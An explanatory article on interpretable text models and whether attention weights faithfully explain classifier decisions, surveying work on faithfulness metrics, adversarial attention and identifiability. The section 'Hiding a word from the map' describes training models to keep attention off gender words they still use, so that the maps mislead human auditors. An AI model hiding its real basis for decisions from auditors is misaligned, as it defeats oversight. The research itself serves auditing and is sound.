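# Interpretable architectures for text classifiers and language models

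## What does it mean for a text model to explain its own decisions?

Interpretable architectures are neural networks designed so that each output comes with an account of what produced it. Most neural networks for text are trained for accuracy, and anyone who wants to know why one produced a particular output has to apply a separate method afterwards. Researchers working on interpretable architectures study how much of the explanation the network itself can provide, and how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

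The research covers two kinds of text model. A classifier gives a passage one label, such as "spam" or "positive review". A language model continues a passage by choosing one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. Classifiers still do a great deal of routine work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists spam filtering, safety screening and rating the urgency of support tickets among their jobs, and gives their typical delay as 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model.

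### From words to a score

A network might split the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb" into eight tokens, one per word. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token, then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state for "drags" reflects only that word. A few layers up, it may also encode that the plot is what drags.

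Attention is the step that moves information between positions. For each position, an attention layer computes attention weights that add up to one, uses them to average the representations at that position and others, and adds the result to the hidden state. Between attention steps, feed-forward blocks transform the hidden state at each position separately. Networks built this way are called transformers. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the whole process as a running sum, to which every component adds a result computed from the current hidden state.

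The two kinds of model differ after the final layer, where a classifier makes a single decision about the whole passage. *BERT* (2018) introduced a widely used text encoder that puts a special marker in front of the passage and treats the final hidden state at that marker as a summary of the whole. A small output layer turns the summary into a logit for each label, which is a score that can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. With only two labels, a single logit is enough. For example, a logit of 2.0 for "positive" gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2.0), or about 0.88.

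A language model that has processed "The plot drags but the acting is" computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only "superb", "fine" and "wooden", with logits of 4, 3 and 2, the softmax would turn these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system picks either the most likely token or a random draw from those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 such decisions, each dependent on the tokens before it.

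Text classifiers and language models otherwise work in much the same way, and one task can take either form. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2025) recast sentiment analysis as word prediction. The language model is given a sentence, followed by a few words that introduce a verdict on its sentiment, and the answer is the word it ranks as most likely to come next. There is again a single decision to explain, but explanation becomes harder when the output is longer.

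### Inside or outside the computation

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes built-in explanations from post-hoc ones. An explanation is built-in if the model uses its readable components to compute the output, so that changing them changes the output. It is post-hoc if a separate method computes it after an ordinary model has finished training.

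Suppose a researcher trains a small extra network (a probe) on the hidden states of the film-review classifier, and the probe gives a value of 0.9 for "praise for the acting". If the researcher overwrites the 0.9 with zero, the classifier still outputs "positive" with probability 0.88, because it doesn't use the probe's output. This post-hoc probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the classifier uses it. If the designer had made the classifier compute its label from the 0.9, overwriting that number would have changed the label, and the number would be part of a built-in explanation.

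This criterion is less demanding than it sounds. Every hidden state in an ordinary transformer also lies on the path of computation, so the criterion depends mostly on what counts as "readable", and Gao and colleagues concede that the field has no accepted way to measure that. They also count hybrids as built-in, meaning designs where a residual channel carries whatever information the readable part fails to capture. A model could therefore meet the criterion even if its named quantities contributed only a small part of each prediction.

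*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for building explanations into a model. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, while an imperfect one is wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. If the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and Rudin concludes that the user can then trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

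An explanation model can match the original model's outputs without computing them the same way. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, which the original never used. A judge who saw that rule would wrongly conclude that the original model used race.

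How far the argument carries over to text is less clear. Rudin also calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to be interpretable, but the evidence comes mostly from structured data, tables whose columns already mean something. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, for instance, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Text comes instead as tokens, whose meaning shifts with their neighbours, so somebody has to construct meaningful quantities before a simple model can use them. Image recognition has the same problem with pixels, though Rudin expects that designers can build some interpretability into it without losing accuracy. The dilemma also treats an explanation as a stand-in for the whole model, but a person often wants to know about one decision, and an account of one decision can be right without replacing the model.

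### A prediction as a sum

Most interpretable designs for text share a template, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, set it out in general form. They start from linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. People can follow such a model because the inputs refer to things somebody observed, each coefficient has a sign and a size, and the terms do not mix. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then loosen it in two places. Concepts replace the raw inputs, and the coefficients may vary with the passage:

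f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here x is the passage and f(x) is the logit. The quantity hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present, and θᵢ(x) is the weight that concept gets in this passage. The explanation is the list of pairs (hᵢ, θᵢ). With three concepts and invented numbers, the film sentence might come out like this:

| Concept | Presence h | Weight θ | Contribution θ × h |
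|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the acting | 0.9 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Complaint about the pace | 0.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Recommendation to see the film | 0.1 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Logit for "positive" | | | +2.0 |

A logit of 2.0 corresponds to the earlier probability of 0.88. The table shows that the praise outweighed the complaint three to one. It also shows that without the complaint, the logit would have been 2.9 and the probability 0.95.

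The weakness is in θ. Suppose a designer uses a single concept whose presence is 1 for every passage. The formula shrinks to f(x) = θ₁(x), and θ₁ can be any neural network at all. The sum still has the right shape and explains nothing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge this, and say that with unconstrained weights the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. Their remedy is a stability condition. Near any passage x₀, the weights may change only in proportion to the change in the concepts:

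‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where L is a constant that may differ from one x₀ to another. The condition rules out the degenerate example, since a concept that never changes forces the weight to stay put as well. In training, a penalty approximates the condition by pushing the model to behave, around each input, like a linear model with the weights it displays. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also require that k be small, so that a person can take in the whole list.

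Their experiments used images and tables, where "a nearby input" has a clear meaning. The meaning is much less clear in text, where there is no halfway point when "superb" is replaced with "dull". A designer who applies the template to text therefore keeps the sum but has to find another way to constrain the weights.

Ferrando and colleagues show that the logits of an ordinary transformer are already a sum of contributions from the input token, each feed-forward block and each attention head (one of several attention computations that usually run side by side in a layer). So anyone can compute, for example, that head 7 in layer 12 added 0.4 to the logit for "superb". But a person learns very little from this, because head 7 has no name and probably no single function. Interpretable designs make the sum out of terms that a person can understand.

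### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be readable without being true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a text generator trained on human-written explanations produces the comment "The reviewer praises the acting" for a decision by the film classifier. The comment is plausible, but the generator could produce the same comment if the classifier had learned to label sentences with "but" in the middle as positive and the praise had no effect, in which case the comment would be unfaithful.

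Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of re-offending with an explanation and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

Explanations can improve people's work without being faithful to the model, so measuring that improvement does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach a goal, as a third property alongside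 the other two. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg cite Rudin's position but warn against taking it at face value, because a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc method. They also doubt that any explanation is faithful without exception, since an explanation loses information by simplifying and will therefore be wrong for some inputs. They would rather ask *how* faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks or inputs. That seems the more useful question for built-in explanations too, since many of them have a residual channel.

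Since nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" directly, researchers test for its consequences, and the tests lean on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the existing work, which they list without vouching for them:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest.

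Rudin's re-arrest example contradicts the assumption about two models with the same predictions. The assumption of independent parts lets a researcher delete some words and treat the effect as a measure of their importance.

### Deleting the words, or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned word deletion into two standard scores. Their benchmark consists of seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each label. A subset of the input words offered as the basis of a decision is called a rationale. Write p for the probability the model gives to the label it originally predicted. Then:

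comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

If the rationale really drove the decision, deleting it should hurt, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only the rationale should change little, so sufficiency should be close to zero. (The name is confusing: a *low* sufficiency score means that the rationale suffices.)

Suppose the film classifier's rationale is the single word "superb". Deleting it leaves "The plot drags but the acting is". If this lowers the presence of praise from 0.9 to 0.1 and the weights don't change, the logit becomes 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.4. The probability of "positive" drops from 0.88 to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.48. Now suppose only "superb" is kept, with praise at 0.8 and the complaint at 0. The logit is 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6, the probability is 0.93, and sufficiency is 0.88 − 0.93 = −0.05.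 Sufficiency is slightly negative because removing the other words also removed the complaint, which had lowered the probability for the full sentence.

If the classifier had instead given a bad rationale, such as "The plot", deleting those words might weaken the complaint to 0.4 and raise the probability to 0.91, for a comprehensiveness of −0.03. Keeping only "The plot" would leave the logit at 0.2 and the probability at 0.55, for a sufficiency of 0.33.

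DeYoung and colleagues used LIME, a post-hoc method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, to score how much each word in a film review mattered to a classifier. They averaged the two tests over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. LIME scored 0.19 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for words in random order. LIME had clearly found words that mattered, but the drop of 0.19 is small compared with the toy example. The reviews average 774 tokens, and a reviewer probably states the verdict more than once, so deleting one statement leaves others in place. A raw score therefore means little without the random baseline. Sun also cautions that a text with words cut out may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

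### Five conditions

There is still no agreed definition of an interpretable model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) proposes that a model is interpretable to a person if that person, given the same input translated into familiar terms, reaches the same result. For example, if a classifier labels a review "positive", a person told that it contains "strong praise for the acting, some complaint about the pace, hardly any recommendation" should also answer "positive". Under this definition, interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees, since the person and the model may agree on some inputs but not others.

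Checking the match input by input is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ different eight-token sequences. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require the model to compress its input into a few concepts first, so that one check covers every passage with the same concept values. However, a match in results does not resolve Rudin's worry, because a person and a model can reach the same answer for different reasons.

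In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs on its model Steerling-8B, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead base their definition on interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal quantity, made to see how the output changes. They set five conditions.

*Nativeness* means that the quantities in the explanation are used to compute the output, which is the survey's criterion again. *Agreement* means that the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. For example, according to the table above, setting the complaint to zero should raise the classifier's logit by 0.9, from 2.0 to 2.9.

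*Validity* means that training prepared the model for the altered state. Blanking out a word is a fair test only if the model learned in training what a blank stands for. Likewise, if the complaint score never rose above 1 in training, forcing it to 50 does not show how the classifier normally works.

*Interpretation* requires a quantity's name to describe what the quantity encodes, in terms people recognise. *Coverage* requires the named quantities to account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation to show the rest openly. If the film classifier's logit were 8.0, with 2.0 from the three concepts and 6.0 from a residual channel, every line of the table would still be correct, but the table would cover only a quarter of the prediction.

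Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage as semantic faithfulness. Roughly, the first group concerns whether an explanation identifies the right cause, and the second whether it names that cause correctly. A model can do one without the other. Their example is a quantity labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender, a fault called leakage. Turning the quantity down changes the output exactly as the explanation predicts, but the label still misleads anyone who relies on it. Interventions can't expose this fault because they test only how the quantity affects the output. Checking the label takes other evidence, such as whether people shown the texts that activate the quantity independently choose the same name.

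The definition suits the kind of model its authors build. When the last step before the logit is a plain sum of concept contributions, nativeness holds by design and the error in agreement is exactly zero, as Madsen and colleagues point out. The only open questions for such a model concern validity, interpretation and coverage. The definition sets no coverage threshold, so whoever applies it must choose one.

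The promise is also limited, as they acknowledge. It guarantees answers to specified questions, but not that a person could understand the entire network. In the film example, the table shows how three concept scores produce one logit, but not how the backbone, the stack of transformer layers underneath, turned eight tokens into a score of 0.9 for praise.

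## Do attention weights explain what a model decided?

Many text models use attention weights to compute their output, and these weights look like a built-in explanation. If they showed which words led to a decision, explaining that decision would not require a new architecture.

The simplest case is a classifier with a single attention layer. An encoder reads the n tokens of a passage and produces one hidden state for each, h₁ to hₙ. The attention layer scores every hidden state, usually by comparing it with a learned vector, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights α₁ to αₙ. The layer then computes the weighted average

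s = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

and a final layer turns s into a logit. An attention map displays the passage with each word shaded according to its weight. If "superb" has a weight of 0.65 and "The" a weight of 0.02, most people will conclude that "superb" decided the label. Researchers have drawn such conclusions too. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, cite an audit of gender bias in job classifiers that treated the weights on words like "she" as evidence of what the classifiers found most predictive.

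However, the weight on "superb" applies to the hidden state at that position, and the encoder may have mixed information from the rest of the sentence into that state.

### Two maps, one decision

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite the formula in a way that exposes the problem. If the final layer is linear, the logit is also a weighted average:

logit = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ

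If token t had all the attention weight, the classifier would produce the logit zₜ. Each token contributes αₜzₜ to the actual logit, where αₜ is its attention weight, but the attention map shows only αₜ.

The table below gives two invented attention maps for the film sentence and two invented sets of z. Each hidden state in the first set of z reflects only its own word, while in the second set the encoder has shared context between all positions.

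| Token | Weight, map A | Weight, map B | z without context | z with shared context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.9 |
| plot | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.8 |
| drags | 0.15 | 0.02 | −3.0 | 1.7 |
| but | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.9 |
| the | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 2.0 |
| acting | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| is | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 | 2.0 |
| superb | 0.65 | 0.02 | 3.7 | 2.1 |

Without context, the output depends heavily on the weights. Map A gives a logit of 2.0 and a probability of 0.88 for "positive", while map B, which puts most of the weight on "The", gives a logit of 0.02 and a probability of 0.51. With shared context, the logits are 2.02 for map A and 1.92 for map B, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.87. The decision is nearly the same, although a reader would draw very different conclusions from the two maps.

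Even map A is misleading when the hidden states share context. The word "drags" contributes 0.15 × 1.7, or about +0.26, *towards* "positive", because the hidden state at that position mostly encodes the verdict on the whole film. Attention weights are never negative, so the map could not have shown the direction of a word's contribution anyway.

Trained classifiers can come close to the case in the shared-context column. Tutek and Šnajder put all of a recurrent classifier's attention weight on one token at a time and recorded the probability of the correct label. The average was 0.71 for short film-review sentences and 0.89 for news articles, where 0.5 would mean the typical token favoured neither label.

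### Weak agreement and interchangeable weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the main dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested this on seven two-way classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. They also tested question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

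Their main model used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text token by token in both directions and updates a running state as it goes, so each hidden state can contain information from anywhere in the passage. For comparison, they trained a simpler model in which each hidden state depended on only one word.

They ranked the words of each passage by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. The other used the change in the output after deleting the word. Kendall's τ, their measure of agreement, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the LSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and labels. On film reviews it was 0.37, so the two rankings put a random pair of words in the same order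 about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The LSTM's figures for deletion were similar. For the simpler model, the average τ with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion reveals a word's true importance, and that irrelevant words add noise to τ. But noise should have affected every comparison, and gradients and deletion still generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

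For the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often changed the output little, even when one word had started with a large share. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.01 in both cases.

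Such alternatives were common but not universal. When the LSTM predicted that a patient had diabetes, altering the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in the discharge summary determine this diagnosis, so the classifier can't rely on other words instead.

### How many weights can go before the label changes?

The poor results could come from the encoder, which makes each hidden state correspond less closely to its word. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) therefore used an easier test that ignored the words and checked only whether hidden states with higher weights mattered more to the output. Their classifiers predicted the topics of questions or the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible labels. For each test passage, they set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether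 the predicted label changed.

Removing the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in recurrent models whose last attention layer weighted whole sentences, neither removal changed the label in 84 to 90% of passages. The weights may still rank the sentences correctly, since reviews often express the same opinion in more than one sentence.

Comparing rankings gives stronger evidence against attention as an explanation. Serrano and Smith removed hidden states from the top of a ranking down until the label changed, reasoning that a better ranking should require fewer removals. They compared a ranking by attention with a ranking by gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each attention weight. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many passages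 as the attention ranking did. Some recurrent models that attended to hundreds of words kept their label until nearly all the weights were gone.

Context also made a large difference here. Labels changed sooner when the encoder could combine only neighbouring words, and much sooner when there was no encoder. In that last case, attention ranked the hidden states about as well as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, and that people should not treat it as the justification for a decision.

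### "Attention is not not explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence of weak agreement convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each passage, without using those parameters. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, so the search could adjust about 179 weights to reproduce a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the search's success does not show that any trained model would compute such weights. They add that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, so finding a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

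They proposed four tests of their own, using the same kind of LSTM on six of the two-way classification tasks.

**Uniform weights.** Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training classifiers with equal weights on all tokens. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and has a maximum of 1. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics. A model that works just as well with equal weights will also tolerate shuffled ones. They therefore dropped the two news tasks, because they argued that attention can't explain a model's decisions if the model doesn't need it.

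**Random seeds.** They then trained eight copies of each classifier from different random starting points to see how much attention maps vary without interference. The maps for short review sentences were surprisingly stable. Those for patients without diabetes varied widely, so the odd maps that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less remarkable. But this variation also counts against attention as an explanation, because if retraining a classifier produces a different map, the map may reflect the random start as much as the patient's record.

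**Weights in a simpler model.** The third test moved the LSTM's attention weights into a small network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model. The table shows the resulting F1 scores. Its last row uses weights from the adversary in the fourth test.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
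|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contained information about which words matter for the task.

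**A trained adversary.** Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights. Its training objective, which it tries to make as small as possible, was

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. Unlike the earlier search, this required one set of parameters to work for every passage. They measured the distance between two maps with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and about 0.69 for maps with no overlap. On full film reviews, the adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original model. The diabetes task allowed less freedom, since a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Overall, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the per-passage search had greatly exaggerated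 how easy the weights are to manipulate, but also that very different weights are possible.

They point out that the adversary's weights mostly failed in the small network, sometimes doing worse than equal weights. How much this result reveals about faithfulness is debatable. In the toy example, map B would also fail in a network that processes words separately, because "The" carries no information about the film. Yet map B would accurately show the weights that the context-sharing classifier used. The third test therefore shows that ordinary attention tends to pick out informative words, but not that the LSTM's decision depended on those words.

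### What is left of the original claims

The finding that attention weights agree only weakly with gradient and deletion measures still holds, at least for recurrent classifiers. Very different weights can also accompany the same predictions, although the evidence for this now comes from trained adversaries and the claim holds more for some tasks than others. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation in an attention map, but not people who only want a plausible explanation. The idea that the weights are arbitrary has not held up. Shuffling experiments prove little on tasks where equal weights work just as well.

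The results may not extend far beyond classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of adversary for question answering and natural language inference, but could not get it to produce different weights.

### Hiding a word from the map

The freedom to choose different weights matters most when somebody wants to conceal how a model works. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to keep attention away from a list of forbidden words by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

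penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention weight on the forbidden words. The penalty is 0.69λ when they have half the weight and 0.001λ when they have a thousandth of it. The formula does not discourage the model from *using* the words.

One task was to identify whether a short biography described a surgeon or another physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender became a useful clue. An ordinary LSTM classifier was right 96.4% of the time and put 50.3% of its attention on words that reveal gender. When training penalized attention to those words, accuracy stayed at 96.4%, while attention to them fell to 0.08%. A classifier trained without the gender words reached 93.3% accuracy.

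A three-point gap leaves some doubt about how heavily the model relied on gender, but another task removes it. The model had to predict the gender of the person described in a biography, which the pronouns completely determined. The LSTM was right only 63.3% of the time when the pronouns were removed. When they were kept and the penalty was applied, it was right every time, even though it paid almost no attention to them. BERT gave similar results. The method did not always work. On a sentiment task where the penalty applied to attention on the whole review, the LSTM lost much of its accuracy, though BERT did not.

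Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students attention maps from the occupation classifiers and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary maps and for none with manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, not far below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary maps. The study was small, but the manipulated maps were the kind of plausible, unfaithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

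The models avoided the penalty in two ways. The LSTM copied information about gender into neighbouring hidden states before the attention layer. When the researchers set the weights on pronouns to zero after training, the LSTM still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time. A model without an encoder couldn't move information between words, so it learned much larger vectors for the pronouns, which affected the output even with tiny weights.

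An honest developer would have no reason to add such a penalty, so these results don't show that ordinary attention is misleading. They do mean that an auditor who sees only the attention map can't rule out that the developer added one.

### Attempts to repair attention

Tutek and Šnajder blame the way classifiers learn. Training rewards the right label, and nothing encourages the hidden state at "superb" to keep any information about "superb". They therefore added a penalty on the distance between each hidden state and the vector for its own word, eₜ:

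penalty = (δ/n) × (‖h₁ − e₁‖² + … + ‖hₙ − eₙ‖²)

where δ sets its strength. As an alternative, they trained the classifier to fill in masked words as well, which also requires it to retain information about individual words.

Shuffling the attention weights in an ordinary classifier for full film reviews lowered F1 by 13.4 points on a scale of 100. With the distance penalty, shuffling lowered it by 43.3 points. The penalty only slightly reduced F1 with the original weights, from 88.3 to 87.1. It also made single tokens less able to determine the decision. With all the weight on one token, the average probability fell from 0.71 to 0.59 for review sentences and from 0.89 to 0.62 for news.

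Tutek and Šnajder see this fragility as progress because it means fewer alternative attention maps produce the same decision. The fragility shows that the weights matter, but not that each weight measures the importance of its word. Tutek and Šnajder call the method "by no means foolproof", and in preliminary experiments its benefit often shrank when they stacked more recurrent layers.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, added a learned score for each word in the vocabulary:

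s = α₁u₁h₁ + α₂u₂h₂ + … + αₙuₙhₙ

The score uₜ depends only on the word at position t, not on its context. In tests on five datasets with five encoders, including BERT, predictive performance stayed about the same. The explanations were tested by deleting words from the input in order of importance until the label changed.

The gains depended on how they ranked the words. The figures below are for their simplest variant with one common type of attention.

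| Ranking | Share of words deleted before the label changes | Labels changed by deleting the top word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, ordinary model | 44% | 8.4% |
| Attention weight, with word scores | 39% | 7.3% |
| Weight × gradient, ordinary model | 32% | 11.7% |
| Weight × gradient, with word scores | 17% | 14.0% |

A better ranking should lower the first measure and raise the second. With plain attention weights, the word scores slightly improved the first measure but worsened the second. Most of the improvement came when Chrysostomou and Aletras multiplied each weight by its gradient.

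The toy classifier shows why multiplying by the gradient helps. If αₜ increases slightly, the logit changes in proportion to zₜ, apart from a constant. Weight times gradient is therefore close to αₜzₜ, the token's actual contribution, and it can be negative. This product is a better explanation than the weight alone, but attention maps don't show it. It also doesn't solve the problem of context, since zₜ still belongs to a hidden state, which contains context. A more radical solution is to apply the weights to vectors that contain no context, as Backpack language models do.

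### From one layer to many

Transformers make attention maps harder to interpret, partly because there are so many. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so one passage produces 144 maps. Most of them describe how the model updated an intermediate hidden state, several steps before it predicted the label.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to BERT's hidden states (*On Identifiability in Transformers*, 2019). A token's median contribution to the hidden state at its own position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, a different token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. So if a head in layer 10 gives "superb" a weight of 0.4, that weight applies to the hidden state at the word's position, a mixture in which "superb" may be a small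 part.

Even after this mixing, Brunner and colleagues could train a linear map to identify the original token from the last layer's hidden state 93% of the time. The positions in an attention map therefore still correspond to words, though each position also contains a lot of other information.

#### When the output does not determine the weights

Different weights can also give exactly the same result within a single head, so the result doesn't always reveal which weights the head used. Suppose an attention head averages the one-number vectors 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

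Brunner and colleagues prove that the same happens in real transformers when the text is long enough. A head in BERT produces vectors that can vary in at most 64 independent directions. A text of n tokens has n weights, which must add up to one. This leaves at least n − 64 − 1 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output, or at least 63 for 128 tokens. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so small changes in these directions keep every weight positive, and the weights are therefore not identifiable.

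Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed a large peak on the separator token, which divides segments of the input. But effective attention can include negative numbers, so its values are no longer shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that makes the weights identifiable while keeping them positive and summing to one.

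*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises an objection to the proof much like the one Wiegreffe and Pinter raised against Jain and Wallace. A transformer's attention weights cannot take arbitrary values, because the model computes them from vectors of limited size called queries and keys. The paper criticises the proof for largely ignoring the size of the key vectors. It proposes modified encoders whose weights are identifiable for a wider range of text lengths, and reports no loss of performance on text classification.

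#### Large weights on small vectors

Pruthi and colleagues' model without an encoder had made up for small weights with large vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that the opposite happens in BERT without any manipulation. An attention head first transforms each hidden state xⱼ into a new vector f(xⱼ) and then computes

output = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + … + αₙf(xₙ)

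Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each weighted vector αⱼf(xⱼ) instead of the weight αⱼ alone, because a small weight on a long vector can add more than a large weight on a short one. For example, a weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07, while a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.6, which is over eight times as long.

When BERT processed 992 passages from Wikipedia, separator tokens, full stops and commas received very high attention weights, as others had found. But their transformed vectors were short, so they added little to the output. For separator tokens, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two tended to cancel out. BERT also gave shorter vectors to common words, but a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight.

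An attention sink is a token that absorbs most of a head's attention weight. In language models that generate text, it is often the first token. Sinks probably arise because the softmax forces the weights to add up to one even when no position contains anything useful. A head can then add almost nothing to the output by placing most of its weight on a token with a very short vector. An attention map shows the sink as the most important position in the passage, even though its role may be to contribute as little as possible.

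#### Tracing attention back to the input

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two methods to deal with mixing. Both follow the attention weights through all layers back to the input tokens, and both account for the residual connections, which carry each hidden state forward past the attention step.

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to the final position, then adds the products. If "superb" passes to an intermediate position with a weight of 0.5, and that position passes to the final one with a weight of 0.4, the path counts for 0.2. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from the input token to the final position. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) explains that the smallest weight on a path sets its limit, which would be 0.4 here.

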